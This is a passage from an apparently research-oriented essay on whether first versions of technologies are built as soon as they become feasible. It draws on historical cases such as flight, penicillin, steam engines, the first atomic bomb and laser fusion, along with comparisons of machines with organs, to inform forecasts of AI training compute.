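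The broader count includes the transistor, because Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Potter also had to judge whether inventors had worked independently. He considers Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber derivative, since Hancock apparently began work on it only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

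In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Lemley claims that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Both of Potter's figures are far below that, but far above Clancy's. They are higher than Clancy's probably partly because Potter looked only at famous inventions, and people work harder on problems they know are important. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a similar imbalance across more than 40 million journal articles. It counted papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. The results had a long tail, which did not fit the Poisson distribution that Merton had assumed.

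The dates of multiple inventions matter as much as their number to the argument that technologies are built early. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both filed patents for integrated circuits in 1959, which suggests that the integrated circuit had not been possible for long. The electric telegraph, also on Potter's list, is evidence against the argument because a useful product took decades to arrive. Francisco Salvá proposed a telegraph in 1804, others built versions over the next dozen years, and Samuel Morse started from scratch in 1832, apparently without knowing about any of them.

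The rate of multiple invention gives a rough idea of how long inventions wait. Clancy calculates that if a discovery has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is only 12 per cent. Potter did not measure the time between the first success and the second, but if it was always less than five years, his 38 per cent would mean a chance of about 9 per cent a year, and an average wait of roughly a decade after an invention becomes possible. If the second success always came within two years, the average wait would be four or five years. These estimates are probably too high, because many people who were close to succeeding must have given up when they heard that someone else had done it.

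### Did engines decide the date of flight?

Daniel Kokotajlo found that people first flew when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. His finding, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, tests whether technologies are built as soon as they can work, but for a single technology. He had correctly guessed the result and begun writing before he had any data.

The data have some gaps. Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, could not find the power or weight of many of the engines he came across. Most of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up about half the weight. The figure for birds comes from the muscles of one species. Kokotajlo thinks none of this would change the overall picture much, because someone would probably have remarked on an exceptionally good engine, and even doubling or halving the figure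 for birds would make little difference on the graph.

A bigger problem is that other things had improved besides engines. Kokotajlo had heard from a friend that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented, including in wind tunnels. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, takes a similar view. People in the 19th century knew that a flying machine needed wings, propulsion and a means of control, but there were a huge number of ways to combine them. Potter credits the Wrights' success largely to their talent for gathering information, which let them find a working design much faster than their competitors. Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade it was invented in.

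Samuel Langley's aeroplane had an engine more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' for about the same weight, but the aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903. So engines good enough for flight already existed outside the Wrights' workshop, and Langley lacked an aircraft that could use one. But Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, two years before the Wrights first flew in public. This suggests that without the Wrights, powered flight would have come a few years later rather than a few decades.

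An aircraft can fly with a power source that has a lower power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, even in fit people at their peak. Yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft across the English Channel, because its long, very light wings needed so little power that a person could supply it. The ratio at which flight becomes possible therefore depends on how good the airframe is, and in 1903 it happened to be close to that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence and would like to know whether flight was typical.

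### Inventions that came late

Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* says that an invention is late only if people could have made it earlier and someone would have wanted it. Jason Crawford, who wrote it, had previously asked why the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine took so long.

In 1817 Karl von Drais built the first bicycle, a wooden machine with two wheels in a line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A medieval wheelwright could have made every part of it. Pedals were added only in the 1860s, and the first commercially successful bicycle with a chain to the back wheel appeared in 1885. The modern bicycle needed cheap steel and good bearings, so its date is not very surprising. It is harder to explain why nobody built Drais's machine earlier. Perhaps it would have been of little use on medieval roads. Another likely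 reason is that nobody knew a person could balance on two wheels in a line, so nobody tried to build a machine that relied on it.

Penicillin was delayed for a shorter time, but the delay did much more harm. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, when a mould killed the bacteria in one of his cultures. It was unstable, and no one could produce it in large amounts. Researchers largely ignored it for over a decade, according to *Despite The Hype, Innovation Isn’t Getting Any Faster. Here’s Why* (Satell, 2026). Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford then purified it, partly by changing the acidity of the liquid so that the penicillin moved from a solvent back into water. Chemists had used this method for other substances long before 1928. In 1941, the first patient the group treated for an infection, a policeman, improved for several days while they extracted penicillin from his urine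 to use again, but he died after the supply ran out.

So the first use of penicillin was late and still barely feasible. The previous section's estimate for the effect of a delay was r × d, the yearly rate of improvement times the number of years. Almost nobody worked on producing penicillin during the 1930s, so r was close to zero and the delay added very little to the overshoot. The same may be true of Drais's machine, since wooden wheels improved slowly. A late invention is evidence against the premise that people build technologies promptly, but its first version can still be barely feasible if progress stopped while people neglected it.

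Techniques for building tall structures have sometimes improved well before anyone used them to build higher. The Great Pyramid, at about 146 metres, was the tallest structure in the world for some 3,800 years. A pyramid a tenth taller would have needed a third more stone, and the limit was probably what a ruler would pay for rather than what builders could do. By the 1880s, engineers had learned to build large iron bridges, but the tallest structure was still a stone one, the 169-metre Washington Monument. The Eiffel Tower, built with techniques developed for bridges, reached 300 metres in 1889, nearly twice the monument's height. The Empire State Building later remained the tallest building for about forty years, although steel and engineering kept improving. Very tall buildings are expensive and rarely the cheapest way to add floor space, so their height has depended more on money and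 ambition than on technical limits.

### From invention to sale

Many inventions take a long time to become useful after they are first built. In *From Invention to Commercialization*, Klein collected figures on how long inventions took to reach the first year in which their income covered their expenses. He concluded that important innovations usually take between 10 and 25 years. Klein was a licensing director at the chemical company Monsanto and was arguing for long patents, so he had a reason to emphasize long delays.

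His own figures are more mixed. Among 20 major chemical inventions, the interval ranged from 3 years for DDT to 39 for silicones, with 16 for penicillin, and 11 of the 20 took less than ten years. Seven Monsanto products averaged 12 years. Nine innovations from a study by the research institute Battelle averaged 18 years, with 32 for the heart pacemaker and 6 for the video tape recorder. The recorder needed only existing technology, while the pacemaker had to wait for better electronics and materials and also met opposition from doctors and the public.

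These intervals do not show that people were slow to build things, because several of them start with an idea or a discovery, before anything worked, and others start with a working device that was not yet good enough to sell. Chester Carlson began work on the photocopier in 1934, but his invention did not break even until 1955 at the earliest, and then only as a way of making printing plates. The office copier he had wanted took about another five years. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, and 21 years later a newspaper reported that the laser was "finally" living up to its billing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Today We Use Lasers For Almost Everything*. We would expect such long gaps if inventors build a device as soon as it is physically able to work, long before it makes economic sense for most users. If first versions usually performed well above the minimum needed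 to work, more of them would have gone straight on sale.

How long a finished product takes to spread is even less relevant to the premise, because the early-building argument requires only one builder and, for the economic threshold, one user. The roboticist Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, even though copying it costs nothing, because many businesses wait to see how it works for others or do not want to change their habits.

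### When people build promptly

People tend to build a technology promptly when they know what they are trying to make, many are trying, success would bring a large reward, and a failed attempt costs little. Flight around 1900 fitted this description well. People knew from birds that flight was possible, inventors in several countries were competing, the first to succeed would become famous, and a bicycle maker could afford to build a glider and crash it.

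A big enough prize can justify expensive attempts. Klein gives atomic weapons as the great exception to his range of 10 to 25 years, because the American government took them up early and funded several approaches at once on a massive scale. Civilian nuclear power started from the same physics, but without a war to win, it took more than 20 years to become commercial.

Not knowing the goal is harder to make up for. Clancy thinks discoveries are most at risk of long delays when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them and there may be nobody to take over if one researcher gives up. Penicillin and the bicycle seem to be examples. A larger reward would not have helped much, because people did not know there was something to find.

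We can also infer less from a technology's absence when trying to build it would be expensive. Cotra's inference from the absence of a transformative AI model in 2020 is strong for training runs of about 1e23 FLOP, which several companies could afford. It is much weaker for a run of 1e27 FLOP, which nobody could have tried cheaply because it would have taken thousands of times as much computation as the largest run at the time.

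## How inefficient are first working versions?

If people build most technologies soon after they become workable, most first versions should be poor. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) reviewed the technologies that AI Impacts had investigated and concluded that this is nearly always true. The first version of a major new technology usually has very little practical value, but the technology then improves very quickly.

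Several of his examples involve crossing the Atlantic. The first ship to cross using steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to carry a message as long as a couple of tweets, kept breaking down, and failed completely after three weeks. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. They took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

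Korzekwa thinks this happens because engineers improve a design in a few respects at a time, often at the expense of others. A bomber needs much more range to cross an ocean, and the easiest way to get it is to carry no bombs. A team that also wanted a useful aircraft would have had a harder job and might not have crossed first. Theodore Maiman built the first laser, whose spot was too dim to photograph for publication, while his competitors were working on designs that had clearer uses but were harder to get right.

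A first version can be very good in the one respect that decides whether it works. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed just over one. Within a year, according to Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. But early jet engines used a lot of fuel and wore out quickly. The German Jumo 004, which powered the first jet fighter in service, often lasted no more than 25 hours.

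Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford, thought that new technologies typically arrive in a very primitive condition. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw almost no market for computers, and Rosenberg says he was not necessarily far wrong about computers like ENIAC. It used roughly 30 joules for each addition, whereas an AI chip of the 2020s can do more than a trillion simple operations on one joule, which makes ENIAC more than thirteen orders of magnitude less energy-efficient. However, ENIAC was well above the minimum efficiency it needed to be useful as soon as it ran. It could calculate the path of a shell in about 30 seconds, which took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours.

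A new technology can also have low practical value for reasons that have little to do with its efficiency. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephone companies. They had a point at the time, because a laser was no use for telephone calls without optical fibre. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. Korzekwa's pattern is about practical value, so it is only indirect evidence about efficiency.

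### Progress after the first version

Korzekwa's second pattern is that new methods bring a one-time jump in performance and also make it grow faster. The average speed of sailing ships across the Atlantic doubled in roughly 300 years. Steamships then doubled their speed in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. The peak intensity of artificial light doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, but after the invention of the laser it doubled about every six months for over 15 years, an increase of roughly a billionfold.

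He thinks this happens because the first version leaves out many improvements that are easy to find, and because engineers learn more once they have a working device. But he considers the second pattern less robust than the first. Computer hardware is an obvious counterexample, because its performance improved at a very steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

Korzekwa searched for some counterexamples but made no serious attempt at a statistical analysis. He estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. The other two patterns are that rapid progress usually precedes a major advance, and that experts disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. Three cases with better figures show where the first two patterns hold and where they need qualifying.

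### Newcomen's steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, so that the steam condensed and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The water also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which wasted most of the fuel.

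The engineer John Smeaton tested fifteen Newcomen engines around Newcastle in 1769. His results imply that the average engine turned about 0.7 per cent of the coal's energy into useful work, and the best about 0.9 per cent. The earliest engines were probably closer to half a per cent. At that efficiency, the Dudley engine, which produced about 5.5 horsepower, must have burned about two tonnes of coal a day.

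At a coal mine this hardly mattered, because the owner could burn small coal that was difficult to sell. Elsewhere the engine paid only if the work was very valuable. The engine also moved up and down, which suited a pump but not a mill. The best way to run a factory with the engine was to pump water back upstream and let it drive a water wheel.

Newcomen's engine was therefore efficient enough to be economic for coal mines but not for most other users. Some mines would probably still have bought it even if its efficiency had been several times lower. Fuel was a large expense for mine owners in Cornwall, who had to ship in coal from Wales. They were among the keenest customers for James Watt's engine, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel and used about a quarter as much coal as a typical Newcomen engine.

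The best coal-fired power stations now turn more than 45 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, an efficiency almost two orders of magnitude higher than that of the first engines. But the typical engine seems to have improved by less than a factor of two in the more than fifty years between 1712 and Smeaton's tests. For mine owners with nearly free coal, even an inefficient engine was worth building, and they had little reason to pay for a better one.

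How well the steam engine fits Korzekwa's first pattern also depends on which engine counts as the first. Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698. It worked, but it wasted even more fuel than Newcomen's engine and could not safely pump water from deep mines, so few mines used it. Savery's pump fits the pattern much better than Newcomen's, which mines bought for decades.

### The Hiroshima bomb

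The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split. If all of it had split, the bomb would have released as much energy as about 1.1 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the equivalent of about 15,000 tonnes, or 1.4 per cent of that. The uranium became so hot that it blew itself apart, which stopped the chain reaction within about a millionth of a second.

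Even so, the bomb was far more powerful than any explosive before it. It weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released some 3,400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. To match TNT, it would have needed to split only 0.0004 per cent of its uranium, because one kilogram of the fuel holds as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT. A device can thus be very inefficient without being barely feasible, provided that the minimum efficiency it needs is low enough.

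The bomb used nearly all the highly enriched uranium that the United States had produced. The first atomic bombs were also probably less cost-effective than the conventional bombing they replaced, although later ones were much cheaper. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29 bombers carrying conventional bombs could have done the same damage. Those bombers would have cost about $130 million and could have flown again, while the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion.

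The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki three days later weighed about the same but split nearly a fifth of its roughly six kilograms of plutonium. It used explosives to squeeze the plutonium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The designers were so sure the simpler Hiroshima design would work that they never tested it. The same project produced both bombs, so the efficiency of a first version can depend heavily on which design happens to be ready.

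Korzekwa calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows to his first pattern. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built at least one device that was useless as a weapon. The first nuclear reactor, which the same project built in Chicago in 1942, is closer to the usual pattern, since it produced only about half a watt when it first ran. Korzekwa thinks a state that spent billions of dollars on a new AI capability might, like the Manhattan Project, produce a first version that was already dangerous or of great strategic value.

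### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) uses 192 laser beams to crush a capsule of hydrogen about two millimetres across until the atoms fuse. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than its lasers delivered. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that the facility drew more than 300 to 400 megajoules from the grid. The reactions therefore released about 1.5 times the energy delivered to the target, but at most about 1% of the energy the facility used.

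The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, took about sixty years to get that far. Its director, Kim Budil, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who began the work, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The laboratory ended up needing 2,000 times as much. It got there largely by building bigger lasers, from 10 joules in 1974 to about 10,000 in 1977 and then about two million at NIF.

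The first success was hard to repeat, and the second came almost eight months later, with a better capsule. Yields then rose quickly, although the laser energy hardly changed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) attributes this partly to a threshold effect, in which a slightly better target can produce far more energy once the fuel begins to heat itself. The table compares some of the main shots with the roughly 300 megajoules the facility draws.

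| Date | Fusion energy | Share of 300 megajoules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 3.15 megajoules | 1.1 per cent |
| July 2023 | 3.88 megajoules | 1.3 per cent |
| February 2024 | 5.2 megajoules | 1.7 per cent |
| April 2025 | 8.6 megajoules | 2.9 per cent |
| June 2025 | 2.4 megajoules | 0.8 per cent |
| October 2025 | 3.6 megajoules | 1.2 per cent |

The April 2025 shot released 4.13 times the energy the lasers delivered, which was still the record in October 2026. The last two shots in the table had other purposes. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), the June shot tested windows that let X-rays out of the target, and the October shot exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that NIF had achieved ignition 11 times by June 2026, up from eight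 in late May 2025.

In February 2026, NIF's director said that debris from the powerful shots was also damaging the optics, and that the laboratory had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules while it made repairs (Brunton 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should allow yields above 30 megajoules from 2032 if it is funded, but 30 megajoules is still only a tenth of the 300 megajoules.

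A simple formula shows how far this is from a power station. Let η be the share of the grid's electricity that becomes laser light, G the fusion energy divided by the laser energy, and ε the share of the fusion energy that a generator can turn back into electricity. The plant breaks even when

η × G × ε = 1

For NIF, η is about 0.7 per cent. If ε were 40 per cent, G would have to be about 370, roughly 90 times the record, for NIF to generate as much electricity as it uses. With a 10 per cent efficient laser, G would have to be only 25. Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* gives about 100 as the gain that a viable plant would need. With the better laser, such a plant would use a quarter of its electricity to run itself. It would also have to fire around ten times a second, while NIF fires single shots with long preparation in between.

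As a source of electricity, NIF has passed a physical threshold but is still far from the economic one. However, the US government built it mainly for nuclear weapons research, and it is already useful for that because it can supply neutrons for testing plutonium without producing more energy than it uses. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, approved the next stage of the upgrade.

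### How often first versions overshoot

These cases cannot show how often first versions start well above the minimum. The closest thing to a count is AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities, which it expanded in 2020 to 37 technological trends, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a hundred years on at least one measure:

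- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- Alcock and Brown's flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature

A jump can equal a hundred years of earlier progress and still be small in size if that progress was slow. If a trend improves by r orders of magnitude a year, a jump of J orders of magnitude equals J/r years of progress. The George Washington Bridge had a span almost twice as long as any before it, an increase of less than 0.3 orders of magnitude, but spans had been growing so slowly that this equalled more than a century of progress. The atomic bomb's jump was large both in size and in years of progress.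 Chemical explosives had improved by only about 20 per cent in the previous hundred years, and at that rate a 3,400-fold improvement would have taken about 4,500 years.

Several of the jumps have little to do with better technology. Korzekwa thinks money and ambition explain many of the records for large ships, as they do for tall buildings.

The survey also compares each device with the previous record, whereas overshoot is measured against the minimum the device needed to work. A barely feasible device can therefore still be a discontinuity, as Alcock and Brown's aeroplane and the 1858 cable both were. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours, when the fastest liners took more than four days. An aeroplane would have stalled at the speed of a ship, so any that could cross at all was bound to beat the record easily, even if it crash-landed at the other end. The 1858 cable set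 a record for the speed of a message but failed within three weeks.

Large jumps were uncommon even on AI Impacts' own measure. About a third of the trends had at least one, and they made up about 1.4 per cent of new records. If each ordinary record improves a technology by 0.1 orders of magnitude and each large jump doubles its performance, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the record that crosses a given threshold is a large jump. Jumps are probably even rarer among technologies in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that people had suggested as likely to contain them. It also often found earlier progress that made a supposed jump much smaller or removed it. For example, the argon flash of the 1940s, a very bright light, came between ordinary lamps and the laser.

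The survey therefore gives some evidence that large overshoots are rare. But it could easily miss one, because a new device that nobody had a measure for would not appear in any of the trends.

### How much improvement is left

An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Many other products show a similar pattern, with different percentages. In symbols, if the first unit costs c₁, the unit that brings the total to x costs

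c(x) = c₁ × x^(−b)

and each doubling of the total lowers the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−b). For a fall of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. The table shows how much cheaper a product becomes after ten and after twenty doublings.

| Fall in cost per doubling | After a thousandfold increase in total output | After a millionfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 3 times cheaper | 8 times cheaper |
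| 20 per cent | 9 times cheaper | 87 times cheaper |
| 30 per cent | 35 times cheaper | about 1,250 times cheaper |

A product with a typical curve thus becomes roughly 10 to 100 times cheaper if people make a great many of it. One that few people want may never become that much cheaper, even if it starts out just as crude.

The curve also helps explain why progress is fast after the first version. Doubling total production takes one more unit when only one has been made, but a million more when a million have been made. A factory that makes 100 units a year will therefore go through most of its doublings early on. If annual output grows exponentially instead, the cost falls by about the same percentage every year, and it is hard to tell whether production made the product cheaper or whether research would have done so anyway. Rosenberg cites surveys in which companies spent around 80 per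 cent of their research and development budgets on improving existing products, so production and research tend to increase together.

A technology's cost can improve far more than its physical efficiency. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019, a more than 250-fold drop. The first practical silicon solar cell, which Bell Labs built in 1954, turned about 6 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, and good panels today manage about 22 to 24 per cent, roughly a fourfold improvement. A simple silicon cell cannot get much above 30 per cent, so the first one already achieved about a fifth of what is physically possible.

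Experience curves also tend to start late. The prices above begin about twenty years after the first silicon cell because there was hardly a market before then. The curves usually omit the improvement between the first working device and the first commercial product, so they probably understate how poor the first version was.

### Which technologies people remember

People remember the telegraph, the computer and the aeroplane because they improved so much, and any technology that improved a lot will look poor at the start. Lists of great technological advances tend to leave out technologies that changed little, such as the safety pin, which was already much like today's when Walter Hunt patented it in 1849. The drug in aspirin has not changed since it went on sale in 1899, though doctors have found new uses for it.

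Failures are also missing from the evidence. Rosenberg says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, but he chose to discuss only technologies with large economic effects and called his evidence anecdotal. Korzekwa acknowledges a similar bias, since most of the technologies he studied were first considered for AI Impacts' survey, which favoured advances with a clear measure of progress.

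To see how much this could matter, suppose inventors produce 1,000 new devices. Of these, 400 start out about as good as they will ever be, and 600 start out a hundred times worse than they could be. Sixty of the poor ones improve greatly and become famous, and people give up on the other 540. A historian who studies the famous ones will find that every first version was terrible and then improved quickly. In reality, 60 per cent were terrible, and only one in ten of those improved. In this example, selection exaggerates Korzekwa's first two patterns, the second much more than the first.

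Leaving out the failures makes the first pattern look weaker than it is, because most of them were poor devices. If the historian added the 540 failures to the 60 successes but still overlooked the safety pins, the share of terrible first versions would stay at 100 per cent. Including the safety pins, which were good from the beginning, would lower it.

Judging whether a device barely worked takes less hindsight than judging how much it could improve. Engineers in 1858 could see that the Atlantic telegraph cable had failed after three weeks. But nobody in 1712 could have known that steam power would become almost a hundred times more efficient, because the theory of heat engines' limits was more than a century away. The evidence that first versions only just work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they leave a lot of room for improvement.

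## The first machines measured against organisms

Organisms give another way to judge how much a technology could improve. Some water plants can use sunlight to double in size in about half a day, so a solar panel that takes years to generate as much energy as was used to make it is probably far from the best possible. Forecasters who start from the human brain need to know how far behind an organism a machine tends to be when it first does the same job.

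Paul Christiano made the main attempt to measure machines against organs, and Cotra used his comparisons in her forecast. He concluded that human artefacts typically need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same level of performance. He put the gap in manufacturing costs at a further 2 to 4 orders of magnitude. The gap in performance was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

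### Christiano's comparisons

| Machine and organism | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude | Main figures behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialysis machine and kidneys | Energy in use | 3 worse | 170 watts on average against a guess of 0.5 |
| Artificial heart and heart | Energy in use | 1–2 worse | Much less than 50 watts against 2.5 |
| Solar panel and leaf | Efficiency | 1 better | Panels capture more of the sunlight's energy |
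| Solar panel and water plant | Payback period | 4 worse | 4,000 days against half a day |
| Gas plant and liver | Payback period | 2 worse | 20,000 hours against 12 |
| V100 chip and brain | FLOP per joule | 1–2 worse | 300 times, which he thought about 10 times too high |
| V100 chip and brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse | 1.2 million kilowatt-hours against about 2 |
| Camera and eye | Performance for a given power | 3–4 worse | A camera sensor from 2003 |
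| Machine and animal movement | Energy in use | 2 worse | No calculation |

The payback period is the time a device needs to produce or store as much energy as went into making it. The gas plant turns electricity into methane and liquefies it, which Christiano compared to the liver turning sugar into fat. Some entries are lower than his calculations imply. The gas plant's figures give a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, and his notes settle on about 5 for manufacturing the chips.

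He estimated that building an organ takes roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram of tissue. This counts only the food energy in the organ's fats and proteins, because assembling them adds just 15 to 30 per cent or so. He thought the true figure was less than ten times higher, since predators are supposed to recover about 10 per cent of the energy their prey consumes.

Christiano estimated the energy needed to make a machine by dividing its price by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, as if the maker spent all the money on energy. By this method, a solar panel that costs $1 per watt takes 20 kilowatt-hours per watt to make, and it generates that much energy in 4,000 days if it gets five hours of full sun a day. He thought this method might overstate evolution's lead by up to an order of magnitude. It probably does for solar panels, because direct estimates of the energy used to make them usually imply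 that they generate as much within a year or two. The gap would then be about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

The camera is harder to compare with the eye because the two differ in several ways at once. The best all-round sensor he found used about ten times as much power as an eye, with a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these together gives a gap of at least 4 orders of magnitude. Because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view, he lowered the estimate to between 3 and 4 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about 3.

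Christiano had other doubts. One of his calculations implied that a leaf makes up for the resources used to grow it in about a minute, which is hundreds of times faster than any plant grows. His figure for the liver depends on a wild guess that a fifth of the organ is devoted to storing energy. He also wanted a more representative sample, though he wasn't sure what that would mean, and a better idea of how often the gap exceeds 3 orders of magnitude.

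### How consistent is the gap?

The dialysis figure is probably too high. Christiano guessed the kidneys' energy use from their share of the body's mass, but kidneys use far more energy than most tissue. According to *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds*, they make up 0.4 per cent of the body's mass and account for as much as 8.2 per cent of its energy use at rest. That is about 6.6 watts if the whole body uses 80 watts, as he assumed. *Learning from the kidney* gives 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, or about 6.4 watts for two kidneys of 150 grams each.

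This correction reduces the gap from a factor of about 340 to about 26. However, dialysis does only part of the kidneys' work. If it did a tenth of that work, the gap per unit of work would be a factor of about 260.

On the same evidence, a heart uses about 7 watts. The usual figure of about 2 watts is closer to its mechanical output than to the energy it takes in. An artificial heart that draws less than 50 watts therefore uses less than about 7 times as much power as a natural one, a difference of under one order of magnitude.

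The table has six entries for performance in use, rather than manufacture or payback. Taking the middle of each range, the median gap is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, and it falls to about 1.5, or roughly 30 times, after the corrections for the kidneys and the heart. The standard deviation is also about 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the gap varies a lot, from the panel, which is ten times better than the leaf, to the camera, which is thousands of times worse than the eye.

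The computing entry is also uncertain, in this case because estimates of the brain's computing speed vary widely. Christiano assumed that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which would make it 300 times as efficient as a V100 delivering 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 watts. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would make it 3 to 30,000 times as efficient.

Applying Christiano's typical gap to Cotra's estimate also risks counting the hardware gap twice, because his gap is in energy or mass, whereas she needed to know how many more FLOP a machine would use than a brain for the same work. An AI system can waste energy because its chip performs few FLOP per joule or because its software needs many FLOP for each task, and the two shortfalls multiply. If the total gap is 2 to 3 orders of magnitude and chips account for 1 to 2, about 1 is left for the software. If Cotra had added one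 order of magnitude for the inferiority of human designs, instead of a couple, her central figure would have equaled the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, and her training requirement would have been about a hundred times lower.

### Earlier versions

Most of the machines in the table are modern, so the table does not directly test a claim about first versions. The V100, for example, came out in 2017, more than seventy years after ENIAC. But Christiano added short historical notes on some technologies, and combining them with his main figures gives a rough idea of the gaps between earlier machines and organisms.

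| Technology | Measure | Earlier gap in orders of magnitude | Gap in the main table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels in the 1960s | Payback period | About 6 | 4 |
| Computer chips in 2000 | FLOP per joule | 4–5 | 1–2 |
| Digital cameras in the early 1990s | Performance | 4–6 | 3–4 |

The solar figure depends on the assumption that the payback period fell in line with the price, which Christiano thought had dropped about a hundredfold. For chips, he compared the V100 with a Celeron processor that delivered 5e8 FLOP/s on 20 watts. That makes the older chip almost 4 orders of magnitude worse, though he thought the real difference was closer to 3.

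Earlier versions were further behind organisms, as we would expect from the early-building argument. But these machines were not the first of their kind, and the Celeron was still far from matching a brain. The gaps also closed at very different speeds, which is evidence against a lag common to every field. Chips improved about tenfold every five years, while solar panels took about half a century to improve a hundredfold.

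Christiano had even less information about the first artificial organs. His impression was that dialysis became reasonably economical in the 1960s and that artificial hearts and lungs became possible later, perhaps very recently. He had little confidence that he could work out how cost-effective they were at different times.

ENIAC was a true first version of the electronic computer, and its efficiency relative to a brain depends greatly on how the two are compared. It drew about 150 kilowatts, so each 30-second calculation of a shell's path used about 4.5 megajoules. The same calculation took a person 20 hours, during which a 20-watt brain uses about 1.4 megajoules. ENIAC therefore used only about three times as much energy as a brain for this task, and it was 2,400 times faster. If we instead assume the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and compare operations per joule, ENIAC was about 15 orders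 of magnitude less efficient. The first comparison favors ENIAC because brains are bad at long arithmetic, while the second counts a huge amount of brain computation that a person can't use to calculate a shell's path.

### The machines nobody built

Christiano looked for machines to compare with other organs and mostly found none. He remarked that a machine 100 times less efficient than the organ would often be unworkable, so nobody has tried to compete. The consistent gap he found may therefore come partly from which machines people build.

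To see how large this effect could be, suppose the gaps between machines and organisms are spread evenly from 0 to 6 orders of magnitude, and people build only the machines that are less than 3 orders of magnitude behind. Someone who compares the existing machines with organisms will find an average gap of 1.5, although the average for all the machines, built and unbuilt, is 3. The gaps will also seem to vary less than they do, because the upper half of the range is missing.

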